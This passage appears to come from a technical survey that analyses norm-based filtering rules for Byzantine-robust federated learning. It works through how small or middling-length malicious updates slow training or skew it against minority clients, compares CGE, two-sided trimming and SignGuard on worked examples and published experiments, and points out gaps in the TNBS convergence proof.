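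The ratio L/λ therefore determines how many attackers the theorem allows. If L = λ, the limit is one third of the clients. If L is ten times λ, the limit is 1/12, which allows at most three attackers among 40 clients. If L is a hundred times λ, the limit is below 1%, and the theorem doesn't cover even one attacker among 40.

The theorem also assumes that all honest clients draw data from the same distribution, that their gradient noise has variance at most σ² (a different quantity from Zhou and colleagues' σ), and that the expected loss is strongly convex. Under these conditions, and with a small enough step size, the expected squared distance to the optimum shrinks geometrically to a limit proportional to σ². Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, but Gupta and colleagues argue that many losses are strongly convex near a local minimum, where the result could still apply.

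*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) extends the analysis to clients with different losses. It assumes that removing up to f further clients from any group of m − f moves the group's optimum by at most ε. Its condition is stricter, α < 1/(1 + 2L/λ), which for L = 10λ means that fewer than 1 in 21 clients can be attackers. This matches one of Gupta and Vaidya's conditions from 2019. Under this condition, CGE ends within a constant times ε of the honest optimum.

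That constant can be large. It is 20 in the running example, where dropping the two minority clients moves the honest optimum from 2.5 to 0. ε is therefore at least 2.5, and the theorem guarantees only that the model ends up within 50 of the optimum.

The filter can also work where the theorem doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues tested it on a regression problem with six clients, one of them faulty, and reported L = 2 and λ = 0.712. For these values the limit on α is 0.151, but one faulty client in six makes α 0.167, so the guarantee doesn't cover this test. CGE still finished 0.024 from the honest optimum when the faulty client reversed its gradient, and less than 0.0001 away when that client sent random vectors. The random vectors had a standard deviation of 200 in each coordinate, so a norm filter could remove them easily.

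### How CGE performed in tests

The main experiment in the CGE paper had 40 clients, eight of them faulty. The clients trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network with 431,080 parameters, on the handwritten digits of MNIST for 500 rounds. The theorem covers eight faulty clients in 40 only if the loss is strongly convex and L is below 3λ. LeNet's loss is not strongly convex, so the experiment tested the filter outside its guarantee.

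Gupta and colleagues simulated faulty clients that either reversed their gradients without changing the norm or computed them from wrong labels, replacing each digit y with 9 − y. CGE tolerated both faults about as well as multi-Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values of each parameter separately. The geometric median of means failed against reversed gradients. CGE was also the fastest, taking 0.57 seconds per round with wrong labels, compared with 0.90 for the trimmed mean, 2.23 for multi-Krum and 2.47 for the geometric median.

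These results are good evidence that CGE defends against faulty updates of ordinary length with little computation. They provide little evidence about short updates, because no faulty client deliberately shrank its update or sent zeros. A reversed gradient is as long as the honest gradient it replaces, so the filter catches some by chance and misses others.

Gupta and colleagues also designed and tested a "norm-confusing" fault to get past the filter. Each faulty client reverses its gradient and scales it to the (f + 1)-th largest honest norm. With eight faulty clients, this is the ninth largest of the 32 honest norms, so the filter discards the eight longer honest updates and keeps all the faulty ones. But the faulty updates are still longer than most honest ones, so even this fault isn't a small-norm attack.

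Plain CGE converged slowly when 10 of the 40 clients used this fault. It improved when the server reduced noise by replacing each client's latest gradient with a running average of that client's past gradients. Larger batches, which also reduce noise, helped CGE against reversed gradients. Both findings fit the theorem, in which the remaining error grows with the noise.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* did test a short update. In one of its attacks on Fashion-MNIST, five of 15 clients sent the estimated gradient reversed and scaled to a tenth of its length. Momentum, another form of running average, improved all six rules that pass the paper's robustness test under each of four attacks. It made little difference to CGE under three of them, including the short reversed update. The contrast with the earlier result may come from the number of attackers.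 Five of 15 is exactly one third, where the filter no longer has a guarantee, and reducing noise doesn't stop it from discarding honest updates and keeping shorter malicious ones.

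## How small updates slow and skew training behind a one-sided filter

A one-sided norm filter discards the same number of updates whether the attackers send long vectors or short ones. If they send long ones, it discards theirs. If they send short ones, it discards honest clients' updates instead:

1. In every round, the server discards the hm longest updates, whatever it has received.
2. A small-norm update is never one of them if h is at most (1 − α)/2. By definition, more than half of the (1 − α)m honest updates are longer, and these are enough to fill all hm places. With h = α, this holds for any α up to one third.
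3. All the discarded updates are therefore honest. The server averages αm malicious updates with the remaining (1 − h − α)m honest ones, so the attackers' share of the average rises from α to α/(1 − h). With α = h = 0.2, it rises from 20% to 25%.
4. The honest clients that lose their place are those with the longest gradients, and these tend to be the clients whose data the model fits worst.

The argument relies on counting except for the link between long gradients and poor fit, which is only a tendency. *FedPCA* (2025) offers some support for this link. Clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have higher losses than ordinary clients, so a defence that gives high-loss clients less weight also gives less weight to those with rare data. But a high loss doesn't always mean a long gradient. In logistic regression, for example, each data point's gradient is the prediction error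 times its feature vector. A client with large feature values can therefore send a long gradient even if the model predicts its data fairly well.

The balance of gradients at the honest optimum gives a more definite reason to expect the filter to exclude minorities late in training. At that point, the honest gradients add up to zero. If the clients form two groups, each with similar gradients, the smaller group's gradients must be larger to balance the other group's. In the running example, two gradients of norm 7.5 balance six of norm 2.5. The filter therefore discards the smaller group first, when training should be finishing. The model then fits that group's data less well, which makes its gradients even larger and keeps it excluded.

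### Slowing

The slowdown is easiest to calculate when every honest client sends the same gradient g. Suppose the server sets h = α and the attackers send zeros. The server discards αm copies of g and averages the other (1 − 2α)m copies with αm zeros, which gives

G = ((1 − 2α)/(1 − α))g.

With 20% attackers, this is 0.75g. A plain average would give 0.8g, so the filter makes the slowdown worse. If the attackers send −εg instead, with ε below 1, the output is

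G = ((1 − 2α − αε)/(1 − α))g,

which is 0.625g for α = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, compared with 0.7g for a plain average. The table shows the length of the step as a fraction of its proper length.

| α | Zeros, plain average | Zeros, filter | −0.5g, plain average | −0.5g, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
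| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0 |

The filter does little harm to training when attackers are few, but the harm grows quickly as their share rises. When attackers make up 40% of clients, which is above the filter's breakdown fraction of one third, reversed gradients half as long as the honest ones stop training completely.

Suppose all honest clients have the loss ½(θ − c)² with the same c, and the step size is 0.1. If 20% of clients send zeros, the filtered server needs about 68 rounds to get as close to the optimum as it would in 50 rounds without attackers, while a plain average needs about 63. If the attackers send −0.5g, where g is the honest gradient, the filtered server needs about 82 rounds and the plain average about 73.

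As with a plain average, the server can cancel the effect of zeros by taking larger steps, here a third larger with 20% attackers. But it has to guess what the attackers are sending. If they switch to honest gradients after it raises the step size, every step is a third too long, which could make training unstable if the original step size was already close to the limit. Larger steps also amplify noise. After rescaling, the server in effect averages honest updates from six out of every ten clients instead of eight, which raises the variance of independent gradient noise by about a third.

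### Skewing

With heterogeneous data, the filter can also change where training ends, and a larger step size can't correct that. The running example has six honest clients at c = 0, two at c = 10, and two attackers that send zeros. Training starts at θ = 10 with a step size of 0.1, and the filter uses h = 0.2.

At first the majority's six updates are the longest, so the filter discards two of them. The remaining updates average 0.75θ − 2.5, which is 5 at θ = 10, so θ decreases. After about 18 rounds θ falls below 5 and the minority's two updates become the longest, so the filter discards both from then on. The remaining updates then average 0.75θ, which is zero only at θ = 0. After 50 rounds θ is about 0.41 and still moving toward 0, although the honest optimum is 2.5.

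If both attackers had sent −518 instead, the filter would have discarded only those two updates and training would have ended at 2.5. In this example, a zero update does more damage than an enormous one. The table gives calculated end points for these and other attacks, where μ is the honest mean.

| Each attacker sends | End point with plain average | End point with filter |
|---|---|---|
| −518 | 132 | 2.5 |
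| 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| −0.5μ | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| just under 10 − θ | about 0 | about −5 |
| the honest gradient for c = 0 | 2 | 0 |

Reversed gradients with ε = 0.5 push the model past even the majority's optimum. The honest mean μ still includes the minority, so near θ = 0 it points toward a higher θ, and the attackers' reversed updates lower θ. The filter has removed the two clients whose updates would have raised it again. By the end, the attackers' updates have norm 1.5 and the majority's have norm 0.5, so the attack is no longer small-norm, although the attackers' formula hasn't changed.

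The end point of −5 is the worst the attackers can achieve in that direction. To reach it, they keep their updates just shorter than the minority's, so the attackers' updates have a norm of almost 15 when training settles. Short updates are therefore not the most damaging ones that can pass the filter, but they are easy to use. An attacker can send zeros without knowing the honest updates, the filter's settings or even the model.

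Short updates can also hold the model on the other side of the optimum. If training starts at θ = 10 and both attackers send −5 in every round, the filter keeps discarding two majority clients and the average of the remaining updates is 0.75(θ − 5), so the model settles at 5. This result is fragile because a little noise could take θ below 5 and make the filter discard the minority instead. Still, small-norm attackers can make the model settle at either 0 or 5 behind the filter, whereas against a plain average they can only move it to somewhere between about 2 and 3.33.

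### How much of the skew to blame on the attackers

In the last row of the table, the two attackers behave as honest members of the majority. Training with the filter still ends at 0, although the optimum for all ten clients is then 2. The filter excludes the minority with or without an attack, so sending zeros adds no further skew in this example. The filter keeps the minority's updates only when another client sends longer ones.

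The filter harms training in every round without long malicious updates, including rounds with no attack. Attackers can add to this harm, as the −0.5μ row shows.

Some error would also remain under any aggregation rule. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a lower bound by constructing two problems with different optima for which a robust aggregator returns the same result, so no training method that relies on that result can solve both.

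The running example has a similar pair of cases. Suppose the two clients with c = 10 are actually the attackers, and the two sending zeros are honest clients whose loss doesn't depend on θ. The server receives the same ten updates as before at every θ, but the honest optimum is now 0. No rule can distinguish the two cases using the updates, so every rule ends up at least 1.25 from the optimum in at least one of them. The filter reaches the optimum in the new case but ends up 2.5 away in the original, so its worst error on this pair is twice the lowest any rule could achieve.

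*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) lists comparative gradient elimination, the same filter under another name, among rules that rely heavily on honest clients having similar data, and describes their robustness on heterogeneous data as unclear. Zhou and colleagues, however, recommend the filter for such data because of their lemma. Both positions are consistent with the example, where the lemma holds but is too loose to protect the minority.

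### Tests on clients with similar data

The calculation predicts that short updates will slow training but not redirect it when honest clients have similar data and fewer than a third of all clients are attackers. Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a logistic regression spam classifier on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails. They shuffled the training emails before dividing them among 20 clients, six of them attackers. The filter performed reasonably well under every attack, including inner product manipulation with ε = 0.5. By the formula above, that attack would have shortened the filter's steps to about 0.36 of their proper length, compared with 0.55 for a plain average, without changing their direction.

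The filter did slightly worse than plain averaging against the "A Little Is Enough" attack with z = 1.5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the malicious updates passed the filter and that the server then averaged them with fewer honest updates than plain averaging would have. With z = 3, the malicious updates were too large to pass, and the filter did better than plain averaging.

The filter does better in other tests than in the calculation. Ghosh, Maity and colleagues (2019), in *Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback*, argue that attackers who behave like ordinary clients can't make training diverge, because they are a minority. Their argument doesn't account for the honest updates the filter discards. But in their experiments with 200 clients, in which each attacker sent its own gradient times −0.9, training converged with up to 33% attackers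 on MNIST and up to 40% on a linear regression problem.

If all honest gradients were the same, the filter's output would be 0.05g at 33% and about −0.27g at 40%, so the regression result conflicts with the calculation. This may be partly because each client held just 20 data points for a problem with 1,000 parameters. Honest norms would then vary by roughly 15% between clients, so shortening a gradient by 10% wouldn't reliably hide it, and the filter would catch many of the attackers. This may not explain the whole conflict, but the result suggests that the formula, which assumes every attacker passes the filter, overestimates the damage when attackers shorten their updates only a little.

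In *Distributed Newton Can Communicate Less and Resist Byzantine Workers*, Ghosh, Maity and Mazumdar (2020) applied the filter to Newton updates, which are gradients rescaled by the curvature of the loss. Their method also withstood updates multiplied by −0.9 from up to 20% of 20 clients. The server discarded two more updates than there were attackers. With 20% attackers, the same arithmetic gives a step about 0.46 of the proper length, so one would expect this result. Neither set of experiments tested skew, because the researchers gave all the clients similar data.

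The 2022 version of Zhou and colleagues' 2024 paper compares long and short attacks more directly. Three of 20 clients sent either −10 times the true gradient or a random vector 0.8 times as long as the true gradient, and the filter discarded three updates. Zhou and colleagues measured errors on test emails they had altered in one of two ways to mislead the model. They also tried a training method that prepares the model for such alterations.

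| Training method and type of alteration | Filter's error, long attack | Filter's error, short attack | Plain average's error, short attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first type | 19.3% | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary, second type | 31.7% | 31.6% | 31.4% |
| Prepared, first type | 13.5% | 20.5% | 13.6% |
| Prepared, second type | 23.2% | 27.8% | 22.9% |

With ordinary training, the differences are too small to mean much. With the prepared models, the filter did 7.0 and 4.6 points worse against short vectors than against long ones, while plain averaging showed no such drop. The direction fits the displacement argument, but the gap is surprisingly large. If the clients were identical, the filter would keep 82% of the proper step and plain averaging 85%, which could hardly explain a seven-point gap. The clients may have differed more than the described even split of the data suggests.

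### Tests on clients with different data

The H-nobs paper has the clearest evidence about skew. Zhou and colleagues again used Spambase and 20 clients, but gave eight of them only spam and the other 12 only non-spam. Four clients were attackers, two from each group. The honest clients used the q-fair loss with q = 1, which gives more influence to clients for whom the model performs badly. The table gives the accuracy on test emails, followed in brackets by the variance of accuracy across clients. Lower variance means the model performs more evenly across clients. Under attack, the variance covers only the 16 honest clients.

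| Attack | Plain average | Filter (NBS) | Coordinate-wise trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% (269) | 91.9% (331) | 91.5% (316) |
| Inner product manipulation, ε = 0.5 | 89.8% (76) | 87.1% (437) | 90.8% (357) |
| Inner product manipulation, ε = 50 | 61.1% (not given) | 90.3% (94) | 71.1% (186) |

Against the weak attack, the filter was less accurate than no defence at all, and the variance in accuracy across honest clients was almost six times as high (437 versus 76). If 14 of the 16 honest clients had the same accuracy and the other two did worse, a variance of 76 would put those two 26 points below the rest, and a variance of 437 would put them 63 points below.

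The comparison between ε = 0.5 and ε = 50 isolates the effect of update length, because the filter, the loss and the number of attackers stay the same. The filter could discard the attackers' long vectors and average the 16 honest updates, but when the attackers sent short vectors, it discarded four honest updates instead, and the variance rose from 94 to 437. In theory, the attack with ε = 0.5 should slow plain averaging without moving its end point, so the result should resemble the filter's result with ε = 50. Plain averaging reached 89.8% with a variance of 76, close to the filter's 90.3% and 94.

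The match needn't be exact, partly because vectors with ε = 50 shrink along with the honest mean. In the running example, they become short enough to pass the filter once θ is within about 0.15 of the optimum, and θ then fluctuates between about 2 and 2.35 instead of settling at 2.5.

The table doesn't show how much of the variance comes from the attackers and how much the filter causes even without an attack. Plain averaging had a variance of 269 without an attack and 76 with one, probably because the second figure leaves out four clients. That change is larger than the difference between the filter's two variances, 331 and 437. The trimmed mean also had a high variance against the weak attack, so norm filtering isn't the only method that makes results less even.

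These figures all come from single runs and have no error bars. The test set has about 1,534 emails, so the sampling of test emails alone gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for one accuracy figure and at most 1.2 points for a difference between two. The one-point lead of the trimmed mean over plain averaging with ε = 0.5 is therefore too small to distinguish from noise. The filter's deficit of 2.7 points is probably more than test-set noise, but a different choice of attackers or a different division of emails among clients might change it by as much. Only the gap between 61.1% and 90.3% is large enough to trust from a single run. The variances are harder to judge because they depend heavily on a few clients for which the model performs badly.

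The dataset is another reason for caution. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) examines how 50 defences were evaluated and warns that simple datasets such as MNIST can make a defence look more robust than it is. Spambase with logistic regression is also a simple task. But this concern applies mainly to the filter's successes, because an easy task is unlikely to explain any trouble the filter has with short updates.

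The failure was much larger with more attackers. In their 2024 experiments with heterogeneous clients, Zhou and colleagues used the same split of eight spam and 12 non-spam clients, an ordinary loss, and six attackers, three from each group. Under inner product manipulation with ε = 0.5, none of the four robust rules exceeded 65% accuracy, while the attack did not affect plain averaging. A model that labels every email as non-spam would score about 60%.

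Displacement could explain why the filter did this badly. With three attackers in each group, five honest spam clients and nine honest non-spam clients remain. If gradients are identical within each group, the spam clients' gradients are 1.8 times as long as the non-spam clients' at the honest optimum. The filter discards six updates, so it can remove all five honest spam clients' updates and leave the model with no honest examples of spam. With four attackers in total, six honest spam clients remain and the filter discards only four updates, so it keeps at least two of those six clients' updates. This would fit the much better result of 87.1% in the H-nobs paper and the 2024 finding that accuracy on heterogeneous data fell quickly once more than about 20% of clients were attackers. But Zhou and colleagues don't report which clients the filter discarded, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

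They leave this attack out when they rank the rules because they consider the task infeasible with so many attackers and such different clients. That is too generous to the robust rules, since plain averaging succeeded at the task with the same updates. Their wider point is sounder, because a server doesn't know which attack to expect and plain averaging fails against long vectors. Under all the other attacks, the filter's accuracy never fell below 76%, compared with minimums of 56% for the trimmed mean, 46% for Krum and 39% for the coordinate-wise median. The H-nobs results are similar over five attacks, with minimums of 81.5% for the filter, 71.1% for the trimmed mean and 61.1% for plain averaging.

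### The effect on fairness when nobody attacks

Zhou and colleagues also measured the harm the filter does when there are no attackers. They used Spambase, a law school dataset and a credit card dataset, and divided the last two between clients by sex. The table shows the variance of accuracy across clients for the ordinary loss (q = 0) and the fairness-weighted loss (q = 1).

| Dataset | q = 0, no filter | q = 0, h = 0.2 | q = 1, no filter | q = 1, h = 0.2 |
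|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 480 | 396 | 269 | 331 |
| Law school | 559 | 512 | 353 | 451 |
| Credit card | 1,195 | 1,181 | 987 | 1,058 |

With the ordinary loss, the filter made accuracy slightly more even on all three datasets. This counts against the simplest version of the displacement argument, in which the clients with the longest gradients are always the worst served and suffer when the server drops them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Spambase result arose because the filter suppressed some divisive clients by coincidence.

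With the fairness-weighted loss, the filter made accuracy less even on all three datasets. The weighting lengthens the gradients of badly served clients, and the filter discards many of these gradients because they are long. Without the filter, changing q from 0 to 1 reduced the variance by 211 on Spambase, 206 on the law school data and 208 on the credit card data. With it, the reductions were 65, 61 and 123, so the filter cancelled about 70% of the benefit on the first two datasets and about 40% on the third. These are also single runs, but the pattern is more credible than any one figure because it holds on all three datasets.

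## Trimming both the largest and the smallest updates

A filter that discards only long updates can let harmful short ones through, so the obvious repair is to discard short ones too. Basharat and colleagues proposed this in March 2025 as *two-sided norm-based screening* (TNBS), part of a framework that also covers fairness and privacy. Their reason was that arbitrarily small gradients can bias training. This is true behind a one-sided filter, where even zero updates can displace those of honest clients, but not when the server simply averages all updates.

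### How the rule works

TNBS has one parameter, p, which it splits evenly between the two ends of the ranking. In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes the norm of each of the m updates.
2. It sorts the updates from shortest to longest.
3. It finds the p/2 and 1 − p/2 quantiles of the norms.
4. It averages the updates between the two quantiles and discards the rest.

This is two-sided norm trimming with l = h = p/2. With 20 clients and p = 0.4, the server should discard the four shortest and four longest updates and average the other 12. But the paper's index rule, read literally, keeps ranks 4 to 16, which is 13 updates. If four attackers send zeros, they take ranks 1 to 4, and the server keeps the zero at rank 4. If the honest clients all send the same gradient g, the average is then 12/13 of g, or about 0.92g. Starting at rank 5 fixes this, and the calculations below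 assume this fix.

A more serious ambiguity is that Basharat and colleagues use p for the discarded share in one place and the kept share in another. If an engineer sets p = 0.6 to keep 60% of 20 updates, the quantile rule will instead discard 60% and leave eight. If four of those eight come from attackers who send −g, they cancel the four honest ones and training stops.

### Norm bands around the median

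TNBS wasn't the first rule to set a lower limit on norms. SignGuard, the 2021 defence by Xu and colleagues, computes the median M of all the norms in a round and discards an update g unless

0.1 ≤ ‖g‖/M ≤ 3.

A separate test then compares the signs of the updates' coordinates, and the server clips the survivors to length M before averaging them.

SignGuard's band falls between Gupta and Vaidya's ranking and clipping at a fixed threshold. Its limits are fixed multiples of the median norm, so they fall as honest updates get shorter. Unlike trimming, the band doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers, and it discards nothing if all the norms are within range.

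The band allows updates ten times shorter than the median but only three times longer, which fits Xu and colleagues' view that short updates do less harm. An attacker can easily adapt to the lower limit. If 20% of clients send zeros and all honest clients send g, the band removes the zeros and the step is the full g. If the attackers send −0.1g instead, the band keeps their updates and the step is 0.78g, slightly worse than the 0.8g that zeros produce under plain averaging.

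The median is fairly hard to manipulate. As long as attackers are a minority, they can move it only within the range of honest norms. When 20% of clients send zeros, the median of all norms falls to roughly the 37th percentile of the honest ones. SignGuard discards the zeros but still clips the honest updates to this lower median, so even discarded updates can shorten the step a little.

Later defences apply similar bands to each layer of the model separately. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024) discards updates whose norms are too many standard deviations above or below the median norm, and applies a similar test to direction.

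The magnitude test is easier to evade than SignGuard's because it uses the standard deviation. Suppose eight honest clients send updates of norm 10 and two attackers send zeros. The standard deviation is 4, so each zero has a score of −2.5, which is fairly conspicuous. If one attacker sends a vector of norm 1,000 instead, the standard deviation rises to about 297. The server will probably discard that vector, but the remaining zero no longer stands out because its score is only −0.03.

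*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) sets upper and lower limits on norms in a network with no central server, where small committees of clients check each other's updates. It compares the norm of each of the model's four weight matrices with the committee's median and rejects an update only if enough of the four are out of range, because an honest client with unusual data may deviate in just one matrix. The lower limit is meant to catch free-riders, whose updates can be too small to come from real training. *PoCQ* also tests each update's direction, because reversing an update leaves every norm unchanged.

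### Short updates and updates of middling length

Trimming works well against attackers who stay at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose 20% of clients are attackers, the server sets l = h = 0.2, and the honest clients all send g. If the attackers send zeros, the server discards all of them along with an equal number of honest updates, and the average of the rest is exactly g. With the one-sided filter, the average would be only 0.75g. In the earlier example with a step size of 0.1, trimming needs the same 50 rounds as training without attackers, while the one-sided filter needs 68.

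Attackers who know the rule can avoid both ends. Suppose the honest gradients point the same way and have nearly the same length, some slightly longer than g and some slightly shorter. If the attackers send −g, their updates fall in the middle of the ranking. With 20 clients, the server discards four honest updates from the top and four from the bottom. It then averages eight honest updates with four malicious ones:

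G = (8g − 4g)/12 = g/3.

Under the same attack, the step is 0.5g with the one-sided filter and 0.6g with plain averaging. Matching the accuracy of 50 rounds without attackers takes about 85 rounds with plain averaging, 103 with the one-sided filter and 155 with trimming.

| Each attacker sends | Plain average | One-sided filter | Two-sided trimming | SignGuard's band and clipping alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
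| 0 | 0.8g | 0.75g | g | g |
| −0.5g | 0.7g | 0.63g | g | 0.7g |
| −g, of middling length | 0.6g | 0.5g | 0.33g | 0.6g |
| −50g | −9.2g | g | g | g |

The table assumes that 20% of clients are attackers and leaves out SignGuard's sign test. The band removes nobody when attackers send −g, so it performs the same as plain averaging. If the band is used without clipping, attackers can do more damage by sending −3g, which is right at the upper limit and cuts the step to 0.2g. Xu and colleagues found that the band alone failed against this kind of attack, so they combine it with other tests.

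An attacker needs little knowledge to send an update with a middling norm. If clients have similar data, it can compute the honest gradients of the clients it controls, take the median of their norms and send a reversed gradient of that length, without seeing anyone else's update or knowing the exact values of l and h. Even a free-rider that adds enough random noise to reach the median norm does more damage under trimming than under plain averaging. If the noise averages out, the step is 0.67g with trimming and 0.8g with a plain average.

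Some of these attacks are still small-norm attacks, since the earlier definition requires only that each malicious update be shorter than more than half of the honest ones. With ten clients and l = 0.2, two attackers can send updates longer than two of the eight honest updates and shorter than the other six. The server then discards the two shortest honest updates and keeps both malicious ones. Two-sided trimming therefore stops only the small-norm attacks whose updates are among the shortest the server receives.

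Basharat and colleagues describe TNBS as a screen for participants whose gradients are "far away", but a norm measures an update's distance from zero, not from the honest updates. If g is an honest gradient, −g has the same norm but lies 2‖g‖ away from it, while the zero vector lies ‖g‖ away. Trimming by norm removes the zero vector but can keep −g.

### Trimming doesn't cure the skew

In the running example, suppose training again starts at θ = 10 with a step size of 0.1 and the two attackers send zeros. The server sets l = h = 0.2, so it discards the two largest and the two smallest updates.

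While θ is between 5 and 10, the zeros are the shortest updates and the majority's are the longest. The server discards both zeros and two majority updates, and the remaining six average θ − 3.33. This lowers θ to below 5 after 14 rounds. The minority's updates are now the longest, so the server discards them along with the zeros. Only the six majority updates remain, and their average is θ, which is zero only at θ = 0.

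The server has removed every malicious update but still ends up at the majority's optimum, because it also discards the honest clients with the largest updates. It gets there faster than with the one-sided filter, since the attackers' zero updates no longer slow it down. After 50 rounds, θ is about 0.11 with trimming and 0.41 with the one-sided filter.

The same calculation for other attacks gives these end points:

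| Each attacker sends | Plain average | One-sided filter | Two-sided trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| −518 | 132 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5μ | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.83 |
| just under 10 − θ | about 0 | about −5 | about −10 |
| the honest gradient for c = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, trimming ends at least as far from the honest optimum of 2.5 as the one-sided filter does. When the attackers send −518, both rules remove their updates, but trimming also discards the two shortest updates, which belong to the majority once θ is below 5. The remaining four majority clients and two minority clients have a joint optimum of 3.33.

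Trimming removes the attackers for much of the run when they send −0.5μ. But once θ falls below about 0.83, the majority's updates are shorter than the attackers', so the server discards two majority clients and keeps the attackers. Lower limits have this weakness in general, because near the optimum of a large group, the shortest updates come from the clients the model fits best. Discarding those updates removes the gradients that would have kept the model from moving further.

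Trimming can also exclude a minority that the one-sided filter would keep. In the last row, the attackers behave like honest majority clients. While θ is above 5, the minority's two updates are the shortest, so trimming discards them but the one-sided filter keeps them. Below 5, they are the longest, and both rules discard them. Two-sided trimming discards both ends of the ranking, so it excludes a small group whose gradients are either shorter or longer than everyone else's.

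SignGuard's band does slightly better than trimming here, but not by a safe margin. When attackers send zeros and SignGuard runs without clipping or the sign test, θ approaches 2.5 from above. At 2.5, the minority's gradient norm is exactly three times the median, which is the band's upper limit. A small disturbance that takes θ below 2.5 would make the band discard the minority's gradients, and the model would then move to 0. With clipping to the median norm, the model ends at 0 even without a disturbance, because clipping cuts the minority's gradients to the same length as the majority's and the majority has more clients.

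### Why the limit is one quarter

Basharat and colleagues give a lemma and two convergence theorems for TNBS, assuming fewer than one third of clients are attackers. One third is the correct limit for the one-sided filter, but adapting Zhou and colleagues' proof to two-sided trimming gives a lower limit, which doesn't appear in either paper.

As before, G is the rule's output, S is any vector to compare it with, and Δ is the largest distance from S to an honest update. We assume h ≥ α. The first four steps of the earlier proof still hold, so a kept honest update is at most Δ away from S and a kept malicious one at most Δ + 2‖S‖. Only the count in the last step changes, because the server now keeps (1 − h − l)m updates instead of (1 − h)m. Up to αm of the kept updates can be malicious.

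Averaging these distances gives

‖G − S‖ ≤ Δ + (2α/(1 − h − l))‖S‖.

The fraction l appears only in the denominator, so trimming any of the smallest updates weakens the guarantee. If l is at least α, every kept malicious update must also be at least as long as some honest update, but this doesn't improve the bound, because a long update in the wrong direction does more harm than a short one.

As with the one-sided filter, progress is guaranteed only if the coefficient of ‖S‖ is below 1, which now means 2α + h + l < 1. With h = l = α, this becomes 4α < 1, so the guarantee holds only if less than one quarter of clients are attackers.

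The middling attack shows that this limit belongs to the rule and isn't just a weakness of the proof. If the attackers send −g and all of them survive, the output is

G = ((1 − h − l − 2α)/(1 − h − l))g,

which is zero when 2α + h + l = 1. The table gives the step as a fraction of g when the server knows α and sets its trimming fractions to match.

| α | Plain average | One-sided filter | Two-sided trimming |
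|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.14 | −0.50 |

The last row shows that trimming can fail even when fewer than one third of clients are attackers. With 20 clients, six of them attackers, the server discards six honest updates from each end, leaving two honest updates and six malicious ones. The average is (2g − 6g)/8 = −0.5g, so training moves in the wrong direction even though all honest clients agree.

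### Problems in the TNBS proof

The proof by Basharat and colleagues never uses the condition α < 1/3, so it doesn't show where the 1/3 comes from. The condition may come from Zhou and colleagues' earlier work on the one-sided filter, which Ping Xu and Zhi Tian, two of the four people behind TNBS, co-wrote.

The proof also has a counting problem. It divides the sum of the kept updates by m(1 − α), which is the number of kept updates only if p = α. The server then discards only a fraction α/2 of the updates from each end. With four attackers among 20 clients, it would discard the two longest and the two shortest updates. If all four attackers send enormous vectors, two of them remain in the average, and their influence cannot be bounded. The proof does bound the attackers that survive trimming, but such a bound requires the server to discard at least αm updates from the top, so p must be at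 least 2α.

Setting p = 2α is safe against long vectors, and the condition 2α + p < 1 then becomes α < 1/4. Setting p = α relaxes the bound to α < 1/3 but is unsafe against long vectors.

If the server discards a fraction 2α of the updates but divides by m(1 − α), its steps are too short. With 20 clients and four attackers sending zeros, the 12 kept updates sum to 12g and the server divides by 16, which gives 0.75g. The one-sided filter causes the same slowdown, which trimming was supposed to remove. Dividing by the number of kept updates avoids the problem.

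Late in the derivation, the term for the attackers' effect on the step, Bias_Byz, is dropped between one equation and the next, so the final result doesn't account for the bias that surviving attackers cause. With 20% attackers, the middling attack makes the output g/3 instead of g, an error of two thirds of the gradient.

The first convergence theorem also has no error floor (error that remains however long training continues) for heterogeneous data. The theorem can hold only if its assumptions rule out the kind of disagreement in the running example, where 20% of clients send zeros and trimming settles at θ = 0, although the honest clients' average gradient there is −2.5. The general lower bound cited by Allouah and colleagues supports this, since it gives every algorithm an error floor when honest clients disagree.

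The published theory of TNBS doesn't support the claim that it withstands attacks when up to one third of clients are attackers. The adapted lemma supports a limit of one quarter, with an error floor that depends on how much honest updates differ. This doesn't mean that TNBS fails in practice.

### Choosing l and h when the number of attackers is unknown

A server that trims has to guess α, and the risk of a wrong guess differs between the two ends of the ranking. If h is too small, some of the longest vectors survive, and a single one can move the model arbitrarily far in any direction. Setting l too small leaves in some of the shortest vectors, but when honest clients agree, these can only reduce the step.

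It therefore makes sense to choose h and l separately instead of using one p for both. The table shows the step as a fraction of g for h = α = 0.2 and several values of l, again assuming that the honest clients agree.

| l | Attackers send zeros | Attackers send −g, of middling length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Raising l improves the defense against zeros but weakens it against middling attacks. The middling attack is worse in every row, so l = 0, which is the one-sided filter, gives the best worst case. Trimming from the bottom makes sense mainly when the expected threat is naive free-riders or broken clients that send zeros, rather than attackers who will adapt to the rule.

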